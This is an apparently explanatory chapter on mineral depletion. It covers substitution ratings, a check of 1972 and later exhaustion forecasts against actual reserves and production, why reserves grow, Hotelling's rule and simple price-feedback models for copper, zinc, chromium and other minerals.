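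To find out which materials an economy depends on, Goeller and Weinberg invented "demandite", an imaginary substance made of all the non-renewable materials a country uses, in proportion to the number of atoms or molecules of each. Wernick and colleagues recalculated its 1968 composition for the United States. Fossil fuels made up 83 percent and silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of sand, 12 percent. Iron was 1.3 percent, while copper, zinc and lead together were less than 0.07 percent.

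These proportions support part of the argument, because most of what people extract, apart from fuels, is common. But quantity is a poor measure of how hard a material is to replace. Wernick and colleagues note that gallium and the platinum metals are very important to modern products, even though only tiny amounts are used.

Graedel and colleagues looked for substitutes for 62 metals and similar elements in their main uses, which accounted for at least 80 percent of each one's consumption in 2008. They searched the technical literature and interviewed materials scientists and product designers to find the best substitute for each use, then rated its performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor.

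Half of all tungsten, for example, goes into cemented carbides, the hard materials in cutting and mining tools, where boron nitride is an adequate substitute. Molybdenum is a good substitute in tool steels and in light filaments and electrodes, which use 15 percent of tungsten. On the study's scale, 0 means that a metal has exemplary substitutes for all major uses and 100 means that it has no adequate substitute for any. Tungsten scores about 53 when its rated uses are weighted by how much of the metal they take.

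None of the 62 metals had exemplary substitutes for all its major uses. About a dozen had inadequate substitutes for their major uses or did not seem to have any. Aluminium and zinc had fairly good substitutes, but copper, chromium, manganese and lead had no good ones for their major uses. Another review, *Solutions for Critical Raw Materials under Extreme Conditions*, found that it seems unfeasible to remove all the chromium from stainless steel without making it less resistant to corrosion. Silicon, aluminium or molybdenum can replace some of it.

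These ratings describe substitutes for use in existing products, but engineers can also redesign the products. Graedel and colleagues rated the substitutes for rhenium as poor, for example, but they also report that General Electric developed turbine alloys with little or no rhenium when the metal became scarce. High prices encourage such changes, as a later section explains, although Graedel and colleagues think that in many cases no satisfactory substitute is currently available at any price.

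The two sides also consider different periods. According to the foreword to *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, Goeller looked several hundred years ahead and ignored economic, legal and political obstacles. Society could eventually manage without a metal even if removing it from today's products would make them worse. The study by Graedel and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence about the next few decades than about the distant future.

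Phosphorus is an exception over any period because, as Ayres explains, all living things need it and no other element can take its place. When farmers spread it as fertiliser, much of it becomes trapped in insoluble compounds in the soil. He expects the ore to last a couple of hundred years with reasonable precautions.

Substitution can also move the problem to another metal. The best replacement for a rare earth or a platinum metal is generally another metal from the same group, with the same supply risk. *Solutions of Critical Raw Materials Issues Regarding Iron-Based Alloys* warns that niobium and titanium, which could replace tungsten and vanadium in tool steel, are both on lists of critical materials. A material is critical if its supply is important and at risk, which doesn't necessarily mean that little of it exists. Titanium is among the twelve most abundant elements in the crust,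 so using it instead of tungsten would still help against depletion.

In the exhaustion formulas, a permanent percentage cut in demand has the same effect as a constant recycled share. Replacing half of a metal's use is equivalent to doubling the stock, so a large stock would last only 23 years longer under 3 percent exponential growth. Substitution extends the stock's life much more if it also stops demand from growing.

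### Strict saving measures

Henckens (2021), in *Scarce mineral resources*, estimated how much all such measures could achieve together for thirteen scarce materials, including copper, zinc, chromium, tin and antimony. He assumed that the world population levels off at ten billion, that everyone comes to enjoy the services these materials provided in developed countries in 2020, and that the world immediately adopts the strictest possible saving measures.

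Under these assumptions, most of the scarcest materials would last about four times as long on average, even though the services they provide worldwide would increase fourfold. This is an estimate of what is possible, and achieving it would require far more effort than countries are making now.

The fourfold extension also depends on demand levelling off. If consumption is constant, a stock lasts four times as long when a quarter as much is mined each year. If demand kept growing by 3 percent a year, the same cut in mining would delay the exhaustion of a large stock by only 46 years.

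Henckens earlier forecast that antimony would run out in 30 years and zinc in 80. If the average extension applied to both, antimony would last 120 years and zinc 320, still far short of the thousand years he considers sustainable.

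## Checking past exhaustion dates against what happened

Many published exhaustion dates have already passed. Comparing the forecasts with later production shows whether a forecast failed because consumption grew more slowly than expected or because the stock was larger than assumed.

### The 1972 dates

*The Limits to Growth* took its reserves and growth rates from a 1970 US Bureau of Mines volume. Counted from that year, its exponential indices imply that gold would run out in 1979, silver in 1983, tin in 1985, zinc in 1988, and copper and lead in 1991. Mines still produce all six metals, and today's reserves of each are larger than those in the book's table.

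The latest figures come from USGS's yearly fact sheets, including *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), *Gold* (Sheaffer, 2026), *Silver* (Hartingh, 2026), *Tin* (Friedline, 2026), *Lead* (Klochko, 2026) and Tolcin's sheet on zinc. The 1972 table mixed several units. Its 308 million tons of copper were evidently short tons of 907 kilograms, because they equal the 280 million tonnes USGS now gives for 1970. The comparison below assumes that the lead and zinc figures were also in short tons.

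| Metal | Reserves in 1970 (tonnes) | Exponential date | Date with five times the reserves | Latest reserves (tonnes) | Mined in 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11,000 | 1979 | 1999 | 66,000 | 3,300 |
| Silver | 171,000 | 1983 | 2012 | 610,000 | 26,000 |
| Tin | 4.4 million | 1985 | 2031 | over 6 million | 290,000 |
| Zinc | 112 million | 1988 | 2020 | 240 million | 13 million |
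| Copper | 280 million | 1991 | 2018 | 980 million | 23 million |
| Lead | 83 million | 1991 | 2034 | 95 million | 4.5 million |

At today's rate, mines would extract all of the 1970 gold reserves in a little over three years. For oil, the 1972 table listed reserves of 455 billion barrels and an exponential index of 20 years. By 2012, according to Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, the world had produced nearly 1,000 billion barrels since 1972 and had reserves of about 1,200 billion.

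Mercury did not run out either, but mainly because demand fell. Its static index was 13 years in 1972 and 48 years in 2012, when USGS noted that consumption was declining except in small-scale gold mining.

### Splitting the copper error

The copper forecast could have failed either because mines took longer than 21 years to extract 280 million tonnes, or because they extracted that much on time and there was still more copper to mine. To tell which happened, we need to know when cumulative output since 1970 passed 280 million tonnes.

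USGS puts copper output since 1970 at about 712 million tonnes. The International Copper Study Group's *Long Term Availability of Copper* says mines extracted 396 million of these between 2000 and 2022. If 2023 and 2024 added about 45 million, mines produced about 271 million tonnes from 1970 to the end of 1999 and passed 280 million in 2000.

Calculating with growth rates gives nearly the same answer. The International Copper Association's *The Long-Term Availability of Copper* (2013) gives a reserves-to-production ratio of 47 years for 1970, which implies that mines produced 6 million tonnes that year. Output grew by about 2.5 percent a year, reaching 12.1 million tonnes by the late 1990s. At that rate, mines would have extracted 280 million tonnes between 1970 and 2001.

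The copper that the 1972 table listed therefore lasted about 31 years, ten more than forecast. About six of those ten years come from growth slower than the 4.6 percent the book assumed. The other four come from the book's starting rate of consumption. Its static index of 36 years implies that the world was using 7.8 million tonnes a year, well above mine output. *Copper Resources in 1970* (1970), a lecture, put world production at about 7 million tons, which would also give an index longer than 36 years. The book divided reserves by total consumption, which probably included scrap copper that does not deplete reserves.

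All production since 2001 is due to reserves added after 1970. Mines have extracted 712 million tonnes since 1970 and 980 million remain in reserves, so at least 1,692 million tonnes were available in 1970, six times the amount in the table. Companies and governments have added about 1,400 million tonnes to reserves since then, or two tonnes for every tonne mined.

How much of the error to blame on each cause depends on which one we correct first:

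| Copper forecast from 1970 | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|
| 1972 reserves and 1972 consumption path | 1991 |
| 1972 reserves and actual consumption | about 2001 |
| Stock now known and 1972 consumption path | about 2022 |
| Stock now known, actual consumption, then constant use from 2025 | about 2068 |

Correcting consumption alone adds 10 years, and correcting the stock alone adds 31. Correcting both adds 77, because slow growth matters much more when the stock is large. On the 1972 path, the world would have used about 97 million tonnes of copper in 2025, but refineries produced 29 million, including copper from scrap.

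For zinc, almost all of the error came from the stock estimate. According to the production series used earlier, mines had extracted the 112 million tonnes by about 1989, a year after the forecast exhaustion date. A forecaster can therefore predict consumption almost perfectly for two decades and still get the exhaustion date badly wrong by underestimating the stock.

### The lifetimes of 1999 reserves

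IIED calculated that, at constant use, the 1999 reserves of silver would last 17 years (until 2016), lead 21 (2020), zinc 25 (2024) and copper 28 (2027). The first three dates have passed. Copper's has not, but miners had already extracted 396 million tonnes by 2022, more than the 340 million that were in reserves in 1999.

The chapter presents these dates to show when reserves would run out if they were a fixed stock, then explains why they are not. The dates were never meant as forecasts, but they are useful for testing the growth assumptions. At 2 percent growth in consumption, the table has copper reserves lasting until 2021 and zinc reserves until 2019. Mines had extracted that much copper by about 2020 and that much zinc by about 2018. Meanwhile, copper reserves almost tripled, silver reserves more than doubled, zinc reserves rose by a quarter, and lead reserves rose by half.

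Tin is the exception, as its reserves have fallen from 8 million tonnes to a little over 6 million. Mines extracted roughly 6.5 million tonnes over the period, and additions to reserves replaced only about 70 percent of that. Friedline nevertheless describes the world's tin resources as extensive. Tin reserves were also unusually large relative to production in 1999, equal to 37 years of output, so companies had little reason to look for more.

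### A popular timeline from 2010

In September 2010, Scientific American's *How Much Is Left?* placed the limits of various resources on a timeline. It showed indium running out in 2028, silver in 2029, gold in 2030 and copper in 2044. These dates have different origins. The silver and indium dates come from static indices of 19 and 18 years. The gold date comes from the editor of an investment newsletter, who thought there were about 20 years left of gold "that can be easily mined". This is a forecast about the cost of mining and does not imply that gold will run out.

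Silver and gold have almost no chance of running out by their predicted dates, which are still a few years away. To use up today's reserves, mines would have to produce about six times as much silver each year as they did in 2025 until the end of 2029, and four times as much gold until the end of 2030. At the 2025 rate, silver reserves would last 23 years and gold reserves 20, so by this measure neither metal is closer to exhaustion than it was in 2010.

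The timeline contained reasons to doubt its dates. According to its entries, recycling should extend the silver supply by decades, and the Andes might hold another 1,300 million tonnes of copper, more than twice the reserves at the time.

Lithium's exhaustion date, 2560, was the latest but also the most sensitive to growth in consumption. Its static index of 550 years shrinks to 40 if consumption grows by 10 percent a year, which would move exhaustion of the same reserves to 2050. Static indices give dates that are too early for metals whose reserves companies keep replenishing, and too late for metals whose use is about to grow rapidly.

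### Why reserves grow

Exploration adds new deposits to reserves, but much of the growth comes from deposits that companies already know about. A company usually opens a mine after drilling only part of the ore body, and then drills the rest as it goes. According to S&P Global's *Copper RRS 2025* (2026), the ten largest copper producers added 130.9 million tonnes of copper reserves between 2015 and 2024. (A company can also add reserves by buying someone else's deposit, which leaves the world total unchanged.)

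New technology turns known rock into ore by making it cheaper to process. Arndt and Philibert (2025), in a paper for the French institute Ifri, argue that better methods have allowed companies to mine lower-grade copper deposits without major increases in energy use. Higher metal prices, lower wages and cheaper equipment can also turn known rock into ore. IIED points out that reserves could increase for these reasons even without exploration or new technology.

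Silver reserves also depend on the mining of other metals. Hartingh reports that most silver comes from mines that primarily produce lead and zinc, copper or gold. When a company proves a new copper deposit, the silver in it can become a reserve even if nobody was looking for silver.

Some increases in reserves may reflect only a change in what governments count. Australia reports 34 million tonnes of lead reserves, but only 10 million meet the stricter JORC standard. Using the stricter figure would reduce the world total from 95 to 71 million tonnes, which is less than the 1970 total. For copper, the same correction removes 73 million tonnes but still leaves world reserves more than three times as large as in 1970.

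Companies usually stop drilling once they have 20 to 30 years of supply, which keeps reserves from growing even faster. Drilling costs the same whether the mineral will be mined in 20 years or in 40, but the later profit is worth much less today. If a company requires a return of 8 percent a year, a dollar of profit 20 years from now is worth 21 cents today, and a dollar 40 years from now is worth less than 5 cents. The USGS calls reserves a "working inventory" and lists drilling costs, taxes, prices and demand among the limits on its size.

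### A planning horizon

If reserves were a fixed stock, the static index would fall by at least one year every year. Copper's index was 38 years in 1950, so it would have reached zero by 1988. Instead, according to the International Copper Association, it rose to 61 years in 1975, fell to 26 in 2000 and was back at 40 in 2012. It is now 43. Other metals also show no steady decline:

| Static index of reserves | 1970 | 1999 | 2012 | 2025 |
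|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 36 years | 28 years | 43 years | 43 years |
| Lead | 26 years | 21 years | 18 years | 21 years |
| Silver | 16 years | 17 years | 22 years | 23 years |
| Tin | 17 years | 37 years | 19 years | over 20 years |
| Zinc | 23 years | 25 years | 20 years | 18 years |

The 1970 figures come from the Club of Rome, the 1999 figures come from IIED, and Reason took the 2012 figures from USGS. The index for lead has stayed at about twenty years for more than half a century. An index that stays near the same level for decades measures how far ahead companies find it worthwhile to plan.

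Keeping the index level takes a lot of new ore when production is growing. If output is $C$, grows at rate $g$, and companies hold reserves worth $s$ years of output, they must replace what they mine and also enlarge the reserves by $gsC$. Their additions each year are therefore

$$A = C(1 + gs)$$

With an index of 40 years and growth of 2.5 percent, $gs$ is 1, so companies have to add two tonnes for every tonne they mine. Copper has had this ratio since 1970. Additions also have to grow at the same percentage rate as output, doubling about every 28 years.

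A level index is not evidence of abundance either. If people can ultimately recover 150 years' worth of a metal at constant use, and companies always prove 40 years' worth in advance, the index will stay at 40 for 110 years while nearly three-quarters of the metal is used up. It will then fall by one year each year, because there is nothing left to prove. Until that fall begins, an outsider could not tell from the index whether the metal would last 150 years or a million.

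### Were the 1972 dates predictions?

The 1972 book introduced the static index to criticise it, and said that availability in the next few decades would depend on "factors much more complicated" than either index could express, such as ore grades, production costs, technology and substitution. Critics still often cite its table as a list of failed predictions. Reason's article, published for the book's fortieth anniversary, read the static indices as predictions that most of the listed resources "would be entirely used up" before the end of the twentieth century.

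The book's chromium model includes those factors. Reason objects that the computer model "basically ignores" markets and prices. That may be true of the book's model of the whole world economy, but in the chromium model, demand responds to price.

The book itself forecast that, if current trends continued, most of the important minerals would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, around 2070, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. It also depends on demand continuing to grow exponentially. Copper production has grown exponentially, though at little more than half the assumed rate.

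The text only partly supports this defence. It says that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the current growth rate, but does not repeat in that sentence that the figure applies only to known reserves. The discussion of minerals also opens with a quoted warning that silver and tin might be in short supply by the turn of the century, even at higher prices. By 1999, silver reserves were about 60 percent larger than in 1970 and tin reserves had nearly doubled.

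The Limits to Growth also included dates based on five times the known reserves, a sensible precaution that critics sometimes leave out. Several of those dates have now passed as well: 1999 for gold, 2012 for silver, 2018 for copper and 2020 for zinc. The copper date was wrong mainly because consumption grew more slowly than assumed. Five times the 1970 reserves would be 1,400 million tonnes, and mines have extracted only about half of that. The assumed stock was also too small, since output to date and current reserves already total 1,692 million tonnes.

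### Whether reserves can keep growing

The record is strong evidence against using reserves to forecast more than a few decades ahead. It also casts some doubt on resource estimates. In 1970, geologists estimated the world's copper resources, including undiscovered ones, at 1,600 million tonnes. Copper mined since then plus current reserves exceeds that figure, though only barely if Australia's reserves are limited to those that meet the JORC standard.

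Past additions to reserves are weaker evidence that companies will keep turning poorer or deeper rock into reserves at an acceptable cost, because they tended to come from the deposits easiest to find and cheapest to develop. If copper output keeps growing by 2.5 percent a year, companies will have to add about 1,900 million tonnes to reserves in the next 28 years to keep the index constant, compared with about 1,400 million added since 1970.

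Exploration results give some reason for caution. S&P Global's *New major copper discoveries remain scarce; late-stage assets drive growth* (2025) counts 258 major copper deposits discovered between 1990 and 2024, with 1,365 million tonnes of copper in reserves, resources and past production. The total rose by 49 million tonnes in the latest yearly count, more than twice annual mine output, but most of the increase came from known deposits where companies were already doing feasibility work. Such deposits can keep reserves growing for many years, but companies will eventually need new ones.

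Similar worries are at least 45 years old. Cox, Wright and Coakley (1981), in *The Nature and Use of Copper Reserve and Resource Data*, found that US companies had been developing many more copper deposits per decade since 1960 without a matching increase in tonnage, because the newer deposits were smaller or poorer. The country still has 47 million tonnes of copper reserves, or 47 years of production at the 2025 rate. However, Flanagan reports that falling ore grades at several American mines reduced output in 2025. The reserve figure also does not show how much more it will cost to extract copper from poorer ore.

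## Putting prices into the forecast

None of the scenarios so far includes the effect of price on consumption. In the exponential forecast for chromium, steelmakers buy more each year until the supply runs out, with no increase in price as it becomes scarce. A more realistic forecast has to include how scarcity raises the price and how buyers and mining companies respond.

### How scarcity acts through price

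As the cheapest deposits of a metal run low, mining companies turn to ore that is deeper, poorer or farther from a port, and they mine it only if the price covers the higher cost. The price can also rise before costs do. *Why don't many effective altruists work on natural resource scarcity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this works for oil. Traders who expect oil to become more expensive bid up its price for future delivery. Owners then store oil or leave it in the ground to sell later, which reduces the current supply and raises today's price.

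When a mineral's price rises, buyers waste less of it and, where they can, switch to other materials. Recyclers collect scrap that was not worth collecting before. Mining companies extend their mines into rock they had considered too poor to mine, look for new deposits and try cheaper methods.

Some of these responses are quick. Mercure and Salas give the example of the Canadian tar sands, where production became profitable at roughly $85 to $95 a barrel. Intense activity began when the oil price passed that level in 2007, stopped when the price fell below it in 2008, and started again in 2009. Finding a new deposit or redesigning a car takes much longer.

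In the exhaustion formulas, saving, substitution and recycling reduce annual extraction, while exploration and the use of poorer ore increase the stock. All five also push the price back down. IIED points out that scrap competes with newly mined metal, so recyclers supply more of the market when mining becomes expensive and less when new technology makes mining cheaper.

### Hotelling's rule

Hotelling's 1931 article explains how fast the price should rise if a stock is fixed. For example, a mine owner might spend $60 extracting a tonne of metal that sells for $100. The owner can take the $40 profit now and invest it at 5 percent interest, which gives $42 next year, or leave the tonne in the ground and sell it next year.

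If owners expect next year's profit to be less than $42, they will all want to sell now. The extra metal lowers today's price and leaves less for next year, which raises next year's price. If they expect more than $42, they will hold back, and the two prices will move the other way. Owners are content to sell some now and some later only when next year's profit is exactly $42. The same reasoning applies to every later year, so if $p_t$ is the price in year $t$, $c$ the cost of extraction and $r$ the interest rate,

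$$p_t - c = (p_0 - c)(1 + r)^t$$

Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, puts it in words: the net price, which is the market price minus the marginal cost, must rise at the rate of interest in a competitive market. (Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit.)

The market price rises more slowly than the profit, because the extraction cost does not grow. In the example, the price goes from $100 to $102 in the first year, or 2 percent. After 20 years the profit is $106 and the price is $166. After 50 years the profit is $459 and the price is $519, and the price is rising by more than 4 percent a year.

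The rule fixes how fast the price rises, but the starting price depends on the size of the stock and on what buyers will pay. If everyone would switch to another material at $500 a tonne, the last tonne has to be sold after 49 years, when the price on the path above reaches that level. If the stock were too large to sell by then, owners would compete to sell earlier to avoid being left with worthless ore, and the whole price path would start lower. If the stock were too small to last that long, owners would hold out for more and the path would start higher. The stock therefore runs out just as the last buyers leave, without a sudden shortage.

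IIED lists six assumptions behind this result:

- The owner wants to maximise the present value of all profits, now and in the future.
- The mine is too small to influence the price.
- The owner knows the size of the stock and all present and future costs and prices.
- The mine can produce any amount in any year, from nothing to everything it has left.
- All the ore is of the same quality.
- Technology does not change.

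No real mine meets all of these conditions. Exploration and new technology break the rule most often, and can make the value of ore in the ground rise more slowly than the interest rate or even fall. Mercure and Salas (2012), in *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources*, object mainly to the third assumption, because to follow Hotelling's path companies would have to know the mineral's quantity, location and quality and foresee the future perfectly. The next section covers whether actual prices have followed the rule.

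### User cost and the profit of better deposits

The $40 in the example is the user cost, which is today's value of the future profit an owner gives up by extracting a tonne now. That profit could be $106 in 20 years or $459 in 50, and at 5 percent interest either amount is worth $40 today. A factory can usually increase its output until the cost of one more unit equals the price. A mine owner stops earlier, when the cost of extracting one more tonne plus the user cost equals the price.

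Real deposits also differ in quality. Suppose three mines have extraction costs of $30, $50 and $70 a tonne, the price is $100 a tonne, and the user cost is $30 a tonne at each mine. The most expensive mine just covers its extraction and user costs. The cheapest makes a profit of $70 a tonne, of which $30 is user cost. The other $40 is Ricardian rent, named after David Ricardo, who in 1817 explained why owners of fertile land earn more than owners of poor land. User cost depends on future scarcity, but a company can earn large Ricardian rents from a rich deposit even if the mineral is not becoming scarce.

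User cost can therefore fall while extraction costs rise. Suppose mines are using up their good ore but have an enormous amount of slightly poorer ore left. Once they reach the poorer ore, extracting an extra tonne sacrifices no later profit until that ore runs out too. If that is a hundred years away, a lost profit of $40 is worth only 30 cents today at 5 percent interest. In IIED's example, if natural gas became expensive enough for solar energy to replace it, its user cost would fall to zero because there would be no point in saving it.

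### The cumulative supply curve

How much prices rise as mines move from good deposits to poorer ones depends on how much metal is available at each cost. Tilton and Skinner, who usually disagree about depletion, introduced a graph of this in 1987. It shows the total amount of a mineral that mines could ever supply at each price with today's technology, whereas an ordinary supply curve shows how much producers would offer in a month or a year.

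The curve always rises, because a higher price makes more deposits worth mining, but its shape can vary. If it rises gently, a small increase in price makes much more metal available, and even rapidly growing demand raises costs slowly. If it has a cliff, the price jumps once mines have used up the deposits worth mining at lower prices. Skinner's proposed mineralogical barrier would produce such a cliff. If Arndt and colleagues are right that copper has no such barrier, its curve has no cliff, though it could still be steep.

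Yaksic and Tilton (2009), in *Using the cumulative availability curve to assess the threat of mineral depletion*, call the same curve the cumulative availability curve and divide the question of future availability into three parts. Geology determines the curve's shape. Demand and recycling determine how fast society moves along it. New technology and changes in the cost of labour, energy and other inputs shift it up or down. IIED considers the shape the easiest part to investigate, because geologists could measure it if someone paid for the work. Mining companies have little reason to study deposits that are far from profitable.

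Economists have drawn the curve for several minerals. Ames Lab's *Evaluating the long-run availability of lithium* shows one for 2022 with 124 conventional brine and hard-rock deposits. They contain 649 million tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent, the industry's standard unit, or about 122 million tonnes of lithium metal. Eight types of unconventional deposit add 41 million tonnes of carbonate equivalent. For copper, Castillo and Eggert (2019), in *Reconciling Diverging Views on Mineral Depletion*, combined such a curve with several paths for demand. They concluded that known deposits can probably satisfy demand until about 2075. After that, supply will depend heavily on discoveries, substitution and recycling.

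The exhaustion formulas are more useful when combined with the curve, because they can then estimate when mining costs will jump. Suppose that 2,000 million tonnes of a metal cost less than $12,000 a tonne to mine and that everything else costs more than $40,000. If mines extract 20 million tonnes a year and output grows by 2 percent a year, the exponential formula with a static index of 100 gives 55 years. By then, mines would have used up the cheaper metal, and only the more expensive metal would remain. If the curve rises gently, there is no distinct low-cost stock to put into the formula, so a forecaster can only say what the price would be after a given amount of mining.

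### A small model with a price

The simplest way to put a price into the forecast itself is to let consumption respond to it. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that use would grow by a rate $g$ if the price stayed the same, but that the price rises by $h$ a year. The price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. Use then grows at

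$$k = g - \varepsilon h$$

With $g$ at 2 percent, $h$ at 6 percent and $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the higher price takes away 3 percentage points of growth each year, so use shrinks by 1 percent a year. All future use then adds up to a finite amount:

$$\int_0^\infty C_0 e^{-0.01t}\,dt = \frac{C_0}{0.01} = 100\,C_0$$

A stock worth more than 100 years of today's use never runs out. For smaller stocks or other elasticities, the usual exponential formula gives the date, with $k$ in place of the growth rate:

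$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + ks)}{k}$$

| Elasticity | Change in use per year | Static index 50 | Static index 150 | Static index 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0% | 35 years | 69 years | 110 years |
| 0.2 | +0.8% | 42 years | 99 years | 179 years |
| 0.33 | none | 50 years | 150 years | 400 years |
| 0.4 | −0.4% | 56 years | 229 years | never |
| 0.5 | −1.0% | 69 years | never | never |
| 0.7 | −2.2% | never | never | never |

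The stock still runs out if the elasticity is below $(g + 1/s)/h$. With these growth rates, that threshold is 0.67 for a static index of 50, 0.44 for 150 and 0.38 for 400. If the elasticity is below one third, use keeps growing, so a stock of any size eventually runs out. The elasticity matters most for large stocks. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 14 years to the life of the smallest stock in the table, while the largest, which would have lasted 179 years, never runs out.

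The metal never runs out in this scenario, but only because its price becomes very high. Rising 6 percent a year, the price doubles about every 12 years and is 400 times as high after a century. Use has fallen by 63 percent by then, but total spending on the metal has grown almost 150-fold, because buyers spend more in total as the price rises whenever the elasticity is below 1. Many buyers would have given up long before, so the metal would be economically depleted with much of it still in the ground.

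A fixed stock also runs out if the price stops rising. For the stock with a static index of 150 and an elasticity of 0.5, if the price rises for 50 years to 20 times its starting level and then stays there, use starts growing by 2 percent a year again and the stock runs out 127 years from the start. If the price instead fell by 1 percent a year, use would grow by 2.5 percent a year and the stock would run out even sooner. In practice, a price that stays low for decades usually means that companies are finding more ore or mining it more cheaply, so the stock is not fixed.

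The 6 percent annual price rise follows from Hotelling's rule if the interest rate is 6 percent and extraction costs nothing. If extraction costs make up 60 percent of the initial price, the price rises by only 2.4 percent in the first year and faster later. At an elasticity of 0.5, use then grows for 18 years, peaks at 7 percent above its starting level and declines. Total future use comes to about 147 times today's annual use. The rising price alone makes production peak and decline, even though underlying demand keeps growing and the ore never gets poorer.

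Under Hotelling's assumptions, even the stock with a static index of 50 would not run out after 69 years, because owners would foresee the shortage and hold metal back now. With no extraction costs and an elasticity of 0.5, the price would immediately quadruple, halving use. The remaining stock would then equal 100 years of use at the new rate, just enough to last forever as rising prices continued to reduce use. In a market with perfect foresight, a small stock would therefore lead to a high price today rather than the early exhaustion predicted by the simple formulas.

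### Chromium with rising costs

In the Club of Rome's 1972 model of chromium, buyers also respond to price, but the price rises because mining becomes more expensive. The price stays low at first because better technology lets mines work poorer ore without higher costs. Once demand grows too fast for technology to keep up, the price rises slowly and then very rapidly. Chromium use then declines, and mining has almost stopped after 125 years.

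The 125-year lifetime is far short of the static index of 420 years, and only 30 years longer than the reserves would last with unlimited exponential growth. The price response came late, after decades of growth at a low price had used up much of the ore. Over the whole period, mines extracted on average about three times as much each year as in 1970.

A discovery that doubled the reserves in 1970 added only 20 years, for a total of 145, compared with the 25 years added under the exponential formula. The size of the stock therefore mattered slightly less in the model with prices than in the one without them. The extra ore kept costs low for longer, so exponential growth continued for longer. A price response may not protect a stock if it begins only when the cheap ore is nearly gone.

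The 125-year forecast still covers only the reserves known in 1970. The modellers added the discovery themselves at the start of the run, so it was not a response to the rising price. The model therefore leaves out discoveries prompted by higher prices, which the history of copper and zinc reserves shows are one of the largest effects a price can have.

### A model in which price brings in new reserves

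Mercure and Salas built a model for oil, gas, coal and uranium in which reserves depend on price. They sorted the world's estimated resources of each fuel by extraction cost. Resources that are profitable to extract at the current price count as reserves, and producers extract a fixed share of the reserves each year. For oil the share is about 1/44, because world reserves have equalled roughly 44 years of production.

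Suppose reserves are 440 units, so production is 10. A year later 430 units are left, and at the same price production would fall to 9.8. If demand has instead grown by 2 percent, to 10.2, producers need reserves of 449 units, so the price has to rise until another 19 units become profitable. The size of the increase depends on the cumulative supply curve. It is small if many units cost only slightly more than those already in use, and large if few do. This is the same calculation as in the previous section of how much ore companies must add to keep the static index constant, except that here the price causes the additions.

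In one exercise, Mercure and Salas assumed that fuel prices would rise in a straight line and calculated the resulting supply. Oil production peaked around 2060 and gas production near 2080, while coal showed no sign of depletion this century. They do not consider this a realistic forecast because it leaves out technologies that could replace the fuels. When they connected their model to a model of the world's power stations, rising fuel costs led investors to build other types of plant, and the large price increases did not occur.

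The model does not require owners to know the future, which is an advantage over Hotelling's. But it assumes that the share extracted each year will stay constant, on the grounds that it has been roughly constant in the past. Discoveries and technical breakthroughs appear only as uncertainty about the size of the stock, so a higher price does not lead to more of them in the model. The model also leaves out hoarding, speculation and political disruptions to supply, so it can project only long-term prices.

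In the economic model in *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026), extraction becomes more expensive as the stock of fuel in the ground declines, but companies can pay for exploration that partly refills the stock. They choose how much to extract and explore by comparing present and future profits. How soon extraction costs rise then depends on how productive exploration is, which is as hard to predict as the size of the stock.

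### Where price feedback is weak

A higher price does little to increase the supply of a metal that mines produce only as a by-product. If a minor metal such as indium brings in 1 percent of a zinc mine's revenue and its price triples, the mine earns only 2 percent more, which gives it little reason to mine more zinc ore. Refineries can recover more of the minor metal from the ore they already process, but after that its supply depends on demand for zinc. If that demand fell, the supply of the minor metal could shrink even as its price rose. Mining the minor metal as a main product costs far more, so its supply curve stays flat until by-product recovery reaches its limit, then rises steeply.

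Secrecy, like Russia's about its palladium reserves, weakens the connection between scarcity and price. So does state control, because governments with cheap deposits may hold production back. Mercure and Salas report that the oil exporters' cartel OPEC has reserves equal to about 80 years of its production, a far higher ratio than the rest of the world's. When owners of cheap oil hold it back, others have to produce expensive oil early, and the price rises without any increase in scarcity. Price controls can also keep prices too low. After the 1973 oil shock, they stopped prices in some consuming countries from rising enough to balance supply and demand, so buyers there had less reason to save oil.

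Slow mine construction also delays the response. In the small model above, if companies planned a mine at the first price increase and it took ten years to open, the price would nearly double before the mine produced anything. If it took twenty years, the price would more than triple. *From exploration to production* (2024), a study of lithium mining projects, found that the price of lithium carbonate plays an essential role in their development, while the importance of other factors varies from stage to stage. A temporary fall in price while mines are being developed can therefore delay output that buyers will need later.

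Bradley, Auping and colleagues (2025), in *System dynamics modeling of the global nickel supply system*, tested how much price feedback helps when such delays are included. Their model follows individual nickel mines from 2015 to 2060, and they ran it 1,000 times with different assumptions about the energy transition, technology and policy. In the model, a higher price leads, after delays, to substitution, exploration, new mining capacity and more recycling. Price feedback made demand and depletion more realistic and the supply more resilient, but it could not fully remove the risk of shortages. More recycling, longer-lasting products and greater recovery of by-products reduced the risk further.

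Price affects the use of a mineral least when nothing can replace it. In the small model, the elasticity is then close to zero and use keeps growing, so higher prices can delay depletion only by increasing supply. Phosphorus in fertiliser is the clearest example. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post estimates that the phosphate industry earns $45 billion a year, while world agriculture produces about $5 trillion. The commenter concludes that phosphate could become more than 100 times as expensive if it were desperately scarce, and that such a price would make much poorer rock worth mining and encourage recycling.

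This is a good argument that farmers would not literally run out of phosphorus. But if they kept using the same amount at 100 times the price, they would pay $4.5 trillion a year, and the value of farm output would have to nearly double to cover the cost. Wealthy countries could afford that, but many people who already spend much of their income on food could not.

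## Whether prices warn of exhaustion in time

A mineral's price should rise as it becomes scarce, so long-term prices should show whether exhaustion is approaching. Adjusted for inflation, most mineral prices have shown no lasting rise since 1900, although mines now extract many times as much. Some economists conclude that exhaustion is not near, but Theo Henckens, the chemical engineer who calculated that zinc would last 80 years, concludes that prices will rise too late to save much for later generations.

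### Forty-eight minerals since 1957

Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues, in *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, looked for trends in the production, reserves and prices of 48 minerals between 1957 and 2015. They digitised six decades of yearly USGS summaries, kept the minerals with at least 25 years of data, and converted prices to 2010 dollars. They left out the reserve figures for 1980 to 1987, when the tables switched to the broader reserve base and contained errors.

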